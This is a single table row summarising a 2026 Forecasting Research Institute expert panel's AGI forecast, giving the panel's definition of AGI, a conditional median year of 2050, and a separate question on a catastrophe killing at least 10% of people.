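| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Panel of experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional | Year, assuming most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 2050, median under that assumption | Separate question on a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people |
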